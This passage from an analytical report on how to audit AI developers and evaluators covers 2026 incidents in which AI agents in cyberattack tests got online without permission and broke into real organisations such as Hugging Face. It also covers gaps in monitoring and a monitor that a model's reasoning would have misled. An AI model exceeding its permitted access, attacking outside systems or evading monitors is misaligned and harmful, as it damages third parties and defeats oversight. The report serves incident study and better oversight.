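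| Feature of the audit or auditor | Evidence | Strength | Usefulness for AI audits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assigned auditor, central payment, repeat measurements and pay for accuracy, all together | Randomised trial in Gujarat | Strong, but from one industry in one state | High, after some changes |
| Someone other than the client pays | Factory audits and credit ratings | Moderate, mostly correlation | High, and easy to arrange |
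| Repeat measurements or pay for accuracy alone | Timing of changes within the Gujarat trial | Moderate to weak | Good for test results, poor for judgements |
| Good results when others inspect its audits | Link between PCAOB findings and restatements | Moderate as a sign of quality, weak as a forecast | Good if the inspections are a surprise |
| Training and experience in auditing | Factory audits | Fairly weak, one set of correlations | Good, but few people have it |
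| No previous work for the client | Factory audits, though a three-year limit didn't prevent false reports in Gujarat | Weak | Low, because there are few auditors |
| No dismissed predecessor, no announced visits, reliable data behind the conclusion | Brumadinho and PIP | Weak, two cases chosen because they failed | Good as a prompt for questions |
| Low workload and staff turnover | None from the withdrawn PCAOB rules | Unknown | Worth recording from the first audit |
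| General degrees and certificates | No link in factory audits, and Gujarat's auditors had them | Evidence suggests little effect | Low |

Central payment is the easiest to copy. If the eight developers that may need an Illinois audit each paid $1 million into a public fund, the fund could pay every auditor, and no auditor would depend on one developer for its fees. The rule would have to also cover other services, or a developer could reward a lenient auditor with a consulting contract.

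Random assignment is harder with so few organisations. If five teams are qualified and two of them have worked for the developer, the draw is among three. But the developer still couldn't dismiss an auditor for an unwelcome report, which may be the more important benefit of random assignment. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than a year where an auditor needs time to learn a client's business, as an auditor of a frontier developer surely would.

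Gujarat's practice of rechecking one reading in five also needs adapting. With eight AI audits a year, repeating a fifth of them would mean redoing one or two, too few to judge an auditor. A second team could instead redo a fifth of the tests within every audit. If each audit had 50 tests, that would give 80 comparisons a year. Gujarat's rechecks were done by colleges that could never compete for the same audits. A government institute such as CAISI could do this for AI audits if the law gave it access.

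In one respect an AI model is easier to re-measure than a chimney, because the developer can keep an exact copy, while a plant's emissions change daily. But the engineers in Gujarat used the same standard methods as the auditors, and no standard methods exist for measuring most dangerous abilities. The institutes' joint exercises showed that competent testers can get different scores from the same model. If auditors earned a bonus for agreeing with the second team, they would have a reason to use the most conventional tests, and a team that found a jailbreak everyone else had missed could lose money for it. It would be safer to pay a bonus for finding planted faults, and for finding real faults that the second team can reproduce once it knows about them.

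Some of an auditor's conclusions, such as whether a developer's staff feel free to report a danger, can't be checked against a second measurement. Two teams could interview the same employees and disagree without either being wrong. For these conclusions, readers have to give more weight to who chose the auditor, who paid it and who could have dismissed it.

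## Were there early signs before the AI testing failures of 2026?

Researchers could compare good and bad factory auditors because they had thousands of audits to study. AI testing has far fewer failures to learn from, and the first well-documented ones came in 2026, when models under test attacked real organisations. An assessor can use these cases for a small trial of the indicators, asking whether any indicator would have changed beforehand and whether outsiders could have seen the change.

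### The incidents

In July, OpenAI was testing how well its models could carry out cyberattacks. The agents had reduced safeguards and were supposed to work separately, without internet access. Many got online and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) counted about 1,200 agents that had exchanged messages, about 700 of which joined the attack.

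Hugging Face cut the agents off on 13 July and announced the attack on 16 July. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI noticed suspicious activity in its own systems on 19 July, traced it to the attack the next day and disclosed its role on 21 July. Willison (2026) adds in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI learned it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials and found that Hugging Face had already done so.

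That disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. It reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three incidents, the earliest from April, in which its models had broken into real organisations' systems. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that the company had told the models they had no internet access. But the test environment, built by the outside evaluator Irregular, was online by mistake. In August Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January, which its first search had missed.

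Meta and OpenAI models also attacked outside organisations during tests with Irregular, according to Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026). TechRadar's *UK cyber defenses ‘likely’ to be breached, warns AI minister* (2026) reports another case, at Google. It reports that Irregular ran several of the tests, but doesn't specify whether Google's was one of them.

Britain's AISI also had a lapse, from 25 to 28 July. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 19 unsanctioned actions that agents took on the live internet in 10 of 122 runs. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, so they didn't have to break out of anything. Their most serious attempts failed, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

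| Case | Responsible for the test | What an outsider could have known a month earlier | Indicator that would have moved | Detection and disclosure | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | OpenAI | Agents often break rules on hard tasks | Safe conduct, but only in OpenAI's internal records | Noticed 8 days after the main attack began, disclosed 2 days later | Stricter isolation, more monitoring, delayed training runs |
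| Anthropic's four incidents | Anthropic and Irregular | Very little before the January incident. By the later ones, Anthropic had described reckless acts by another model | Safe conduct, if someone had read the logs | Detected after about 3 months (April) and 7 months (January). First three disclosed within 6 days | Live monitoring, and new rules for outside evaluators |
| Meta and Google | Irregular for Meta's, unclear for Google's | Several developers used Irregular | None of the eight. A measure of reliance on one evaluator would have been high | Detection times unknown. Meta's case was public by 7 August | Irregular disabled the faulty test and expanded its manual reviews |
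| AISI's own runs | AISI | Agents often break rules on hard tasks | Safe conduct, but only once the runs had begun | Detected within 3 days, disclosed 7 days later | Tighter internet controls, live monitoring, a search of past tests |

### What insiders knew and outsiders didn't

The most specific warnings were inside OpenAI. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent using an improvised message board and agents going online without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert about the same board, and on-call staff decided the test could continue, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). In early July, the agents' activity brought down an internal service. The repair happened to wipe the message board, and staff then resumed the tests. The leaders who handled the outage didn't know what the team had seen in May.

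The "safe conduct" indicator, which counts incidents during testing, would therefore have changed weeks before the attack, but OpenAI published nothing about these events until August. The other process indicators probably would not have changed, because the problems were not with access, reporting or fixes.

The public signs were much more general. A May 2026 METR report, which Wijk and colleagues link to, found that agents often violated constraints and acted deceptively on hard tasks. An outsider could have concluded that cyber tests were becoming risky, but not that OpenAI's would fail first.

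Anthropic (2026) acknowledges that its own pre-release audits also gave no warning of misbehaviour this severe. The researcher who caught all the planted saboteurs in Anthropic's trial was looking for open sabotage, not recklessness in a misconfigured test. Anthropic had never tested for the mix of real and simulated surroundings that its models encountered.

The share of test tasks that someone has confirmed to be solvable might also have given an earlier warning. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test behind the Hugging Face attack, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. A task the models had never solved was about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as one they had solved. In some of Anthropic's runs, the models couldn't reach their intended target, and some of AISI's instructions wrongly suggested that the task had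 no permitted solution. But AISI saw the same behaviour in runs where the agent had everything it needed, so using only solvable tasks would reduce the risk but not remove it.

The other measure is the share of runs that a person or software monitors as they happen. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company had generally reviewed only a sample of test transcripts, after the tests ended. Attacks occurred in 6 of the 141,006 runs in its July review. A random 1% sample would have had about a 6% chance of including at least one of them, and a 10% sample about a 47% chance. Anyone could have asked Anthropic in the spring how much it monitored, without knowing that anything had gone wrong.

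### Two readings of AISI's lapse

AISI is probably the best-funded institute of its kind, with about six times the American centre's budget. Its lapse may show that money and staff didn't predict safe conduct. AISI had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models, and it admits it didn't revisit that judgement quickly enough. An assessor who looked only at its budget and headcount would have had no reason to ask when it had last reviewed that risk.

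The timing strengthens this reading. AISI's problem runs began on 25 July, four days after OpenAI announced that agents under test had attacked a real company and two days after Anthropic stopped its own cyber tests. In its account, Anthropic says it notified Irregular and the affected organisations on 27 July, but it does not mention notifying AISI, which was testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 at the time. Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions.

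Still, one lapse can't show that funding makes no difference. Suppose a poorly funded institute has a 20% chance of such a lapse in a year, and good funding either halves that to 10% or does nothing. A lapse at a well-funded institute is then twice as likely if funding does nothing. Someone who thought the two possibilities equally likely should, after one such lapse, raise the chance that funding does nothing from 50% to only 67%.

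Funding may also expose an institute to more risk. Developers trust AISI with access to models whose safeguards are switched off, and an institute without that access can't have this kind of incident.

The more favourable reading is that every tester will have incidents, and the good ones find and report them. Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told The Indian Express that AISI "caught it and stopped it quickly". AISI found the problem within three days and stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert, while Anthropic's incidents went unnoticed for months.

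A disclosed incident can be evidence that an institute is careful. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a careful institute has a 10% chance of an incident in a year and would find and disclose 80% of its incidents, while a careless one has a 20% chance and would find and disclose only 20%. A disclosed incident is then twice as likely at the careful institute (8%) as at the careless one (4%). A year with no disclosure is almost no evidence either way (92% compared with 96%). But if careless institutes would find and disclose more than 40% of their incidents, a disclosure would instead be evidence of carelessness.

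Even a careless institute might well have disclosed this incident, because outsiders already knew about part of it. An agent had tried to alter a piece of software, the software's maintainer had rejected the change, and AISI had to tell the platform where it happened. OpenAI had even less choice, since Hugging Face had already announced the attack. Anthropic's July disclosure was more voluntary, because it had managed to reach two of the affected organisations and neither had noticed anything.

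AISI also deserves slightly less credit for the detection than the favourable reading suggests. It caught the agents through its general security monitoring, not through a system designed to watch the test, and it writes that the margin between failure and success was sometimes narrow. Ollie Whitehouse, of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, later warned that detecting such incidents after they happen would not be enough.

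Both readings are partly right. AISI ran an unsafe test despite its resources, but its monitoring kept the test from running longer, and its openness let others learn from it. AISI's search of past tests would be stronger evidence of its quality if it publishes how many runs it searched and what it found.

### Several developers, one evaluator

Irregular built the tests involved in all four of Anthropic's incidents, Meta's incident and at least one of OpenAI's. ITPro's *AI testing firm Irregular the source of 'misconfigurations'* reports that Irregular's website also lists Google as a customer. Because these incidents share a cause, an assessor shouldn't count them as separate evidence that each developer is careless.

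Suppose each evaluator has a 1% chance of leaving a serious fault in its test environment. If three developers use three different evaluators, there is about a 3% chance that at least one developer is affected and a one-in-a-million chance that all three are. If they share one evaluator, the chance of any failure falls to 1%, but a failure then affects all three. The developers also can no longer notice a fault by comparing results from different evaluators.

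Irregular didn't spot a pattern across its clients' logs, although in principle a shared evaluator sees every client's logs and might notice a pattern that no single client could. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* says the incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps. The company also waited to publish until its affected customers had made their own statements, which was considerate towards them but meant everyone else learned of its findings later.

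Irregular's account is also hard to reconcile with Anthropic's. Irregular traces the issue to a single test scenario, in which an invented company happened to share its name with a real website. Anthropic describes a different scenario for each of its first three incidents. The Record noted that Irregular hadn't said how many incidents there were.

Irregular usually has 48 to 72 hours to complete its tests. This short deadline may have been a warning because it leaves little time to check that an environment is sealed, even though it would look excellent by the "time to report" indicator. Irregular doesn't blame the deadline for what happened.

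Anthropic now asks every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to check that the test environment is isolated before each test, confirm that the tasks are solvable, tell the model what is off limits and monitor the runs live. If an evaluator followed these rules for all its clients, its tests for other developers would become safer too.

### Hindsight and the missing cases

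OpenAI writes that some early signals could have led to a faster response "with the benefit of hindsight", but its account doesn't include the number of similar alerts that led to nothing. If its staff handled 300 alerts about odd behaviour in those weeks and 3 of them concerned the later attackers, stopping the test at every alert would have caused 297 needless stops. If they handled only 10 alerts, including those 3, it would have caused 7.

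Not every failure can be excused because the signs are clearer in hindsight, though. The May observation and the June alert concerned the same message board, but the people responding to the July outage still hadn't heard about the May observation more than five weeks after it was made. A surprise drill could measure that kind of delay before any disaster, as long as the practice warning starts with a junior team.

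Whether tasks are solvable and whether testers monitor runs live are both measures that come from looking back at failures, so they need the same caution. Nobody knows how many testers use unsolvable tasks or barely monitor their runs without any incident. Both measures are worth recording, but only future cases can show whether they predict failures.

There are also very few cases. After the first two disclosures, the law firm Lowenstein Sandler cautioned in *What Anthropic's July 30 evaluation review adds for organizations deploying AI agents* that those disclosures didn't establish an industry-wide pattern. More disclosures have followed, but the main ones involve about three separate failures, at OpenAI, at Irregular and its clients, and at AISI.

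The cases cluster in July and August partly because people started looking. Anthropic's earliest incident dates from January, but the company searched for incidents only after OpenAI's disclosure. The count is still changing. TechRadar reports that OpenAI has notified more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, and that one agent hacked an Australian government website in June.

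Even the known cases are hard to count consistently. OECD's *AI Security Testing Failures Lead to Unauthorized System Access* (2026), an entry in a public database of AI incidents, combines three developers' cases involving Irregular in one record. Rates are even harder to compare. AISI had 10 affected runs out of 122, or 82 per 1,000, while Anthropic had 6 out of 141,006, or 0.04 per 1,000. This roughly 1,900-fold difference doesn't show how much more dangerous AISI's testing was, because AISI's figure covers only the test that went wrong, while Anthropic's covers every run in its July review.

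The biggest gap is the missing records from bodies without a known incident. The American centre has disclosed no incidents, which might mean that it isolates its tests well, runs few risky ones or hasn't searched its logs. Nobody can use it as a comparison for AISI without knowing which explanation is right.

A clean record means more after a thorough search. Anthropic's second search covered about 481 million transcripts, and an AI model reviewed the 9.2 million that looked suspicious. The search found the same four incidents and no others as serious. But the first search had found only three of those four, and one of Anthropic's new monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's written reasoning led it to conclude that nothing was real. A body that reports no incidents should therefore report how it searched. It could plant a few fake incidents in its logs and publish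 how many the search found.

### Who could keep better records?

The most detailed outside record so far comes from METR. Two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI and studied about 1,300 transcripts. They concluded that the agents had attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test would score them, not to steal the answers. The three took no payment, but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

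OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions, almost all about what the agents did and why. OpenAI also chose the period to investigate, 26 June to 13 July, and could remove confidential information from the report. The investigation didn't cover the May observation, OpenAI's safeguards or its response to the attack. So the only account of why staff let the tests continue, which matters most for judging early signs, is OpenAI's own.

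The investigators also relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, to read the transcripts, and they couldn't rule out that it had misled them. Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that they worried a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this affected some of their wording and redactions, though they stand by their conclusions.

The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants these investigations to examine whether training caused the behaviour and whether the planned fixes would work, which could take weeks or months. METR's agreement with Anthropic comes closer to this, since it runs for eight weeks, can be extended if both agree, and lets employees share confidential information. AISI also intends to have METR review its lapse. METR would then have investigated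 OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI, making investigation as concentrated as evaluation, and any blind spot in METR's methods would affect all three records.

A public body could reduce that dependence. Britain's 2026 Budget includes £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit, which will investigate and respond to incidents involving rogue AI agents, according to Professional Security (2026). Ministers also plan a system for reporting incidents and near misses, with reviews of serious cases, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*. But Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute said in ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* that the plans place no obligation on developers. Reporting might apply only to the operators of essential services, who would be the victims of the incidents.

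In that case the unit would learn of an attack only if the victim noticed it, and the two organisations that Anthropic reached had not noticed. The unit would be much more useful if developers and evaluators had to report to it directly and keep their logs for its investigators. It would also need outside members to investigate AISI, because both are part of the same government.

The unit should also collect reports from periods without incidents. Every developer, evaluator and institute could state each quarter how many risky tests it ran, how many had internet access, how many it monitored live, and how many alerts it received and dismissed. If 20 bodies did this for two years, the unit would have 160 reports, most of them probably from quarters without an incident. It could then check whether the bodies that later had incidents had filed different reports beforehand from those that didn't.
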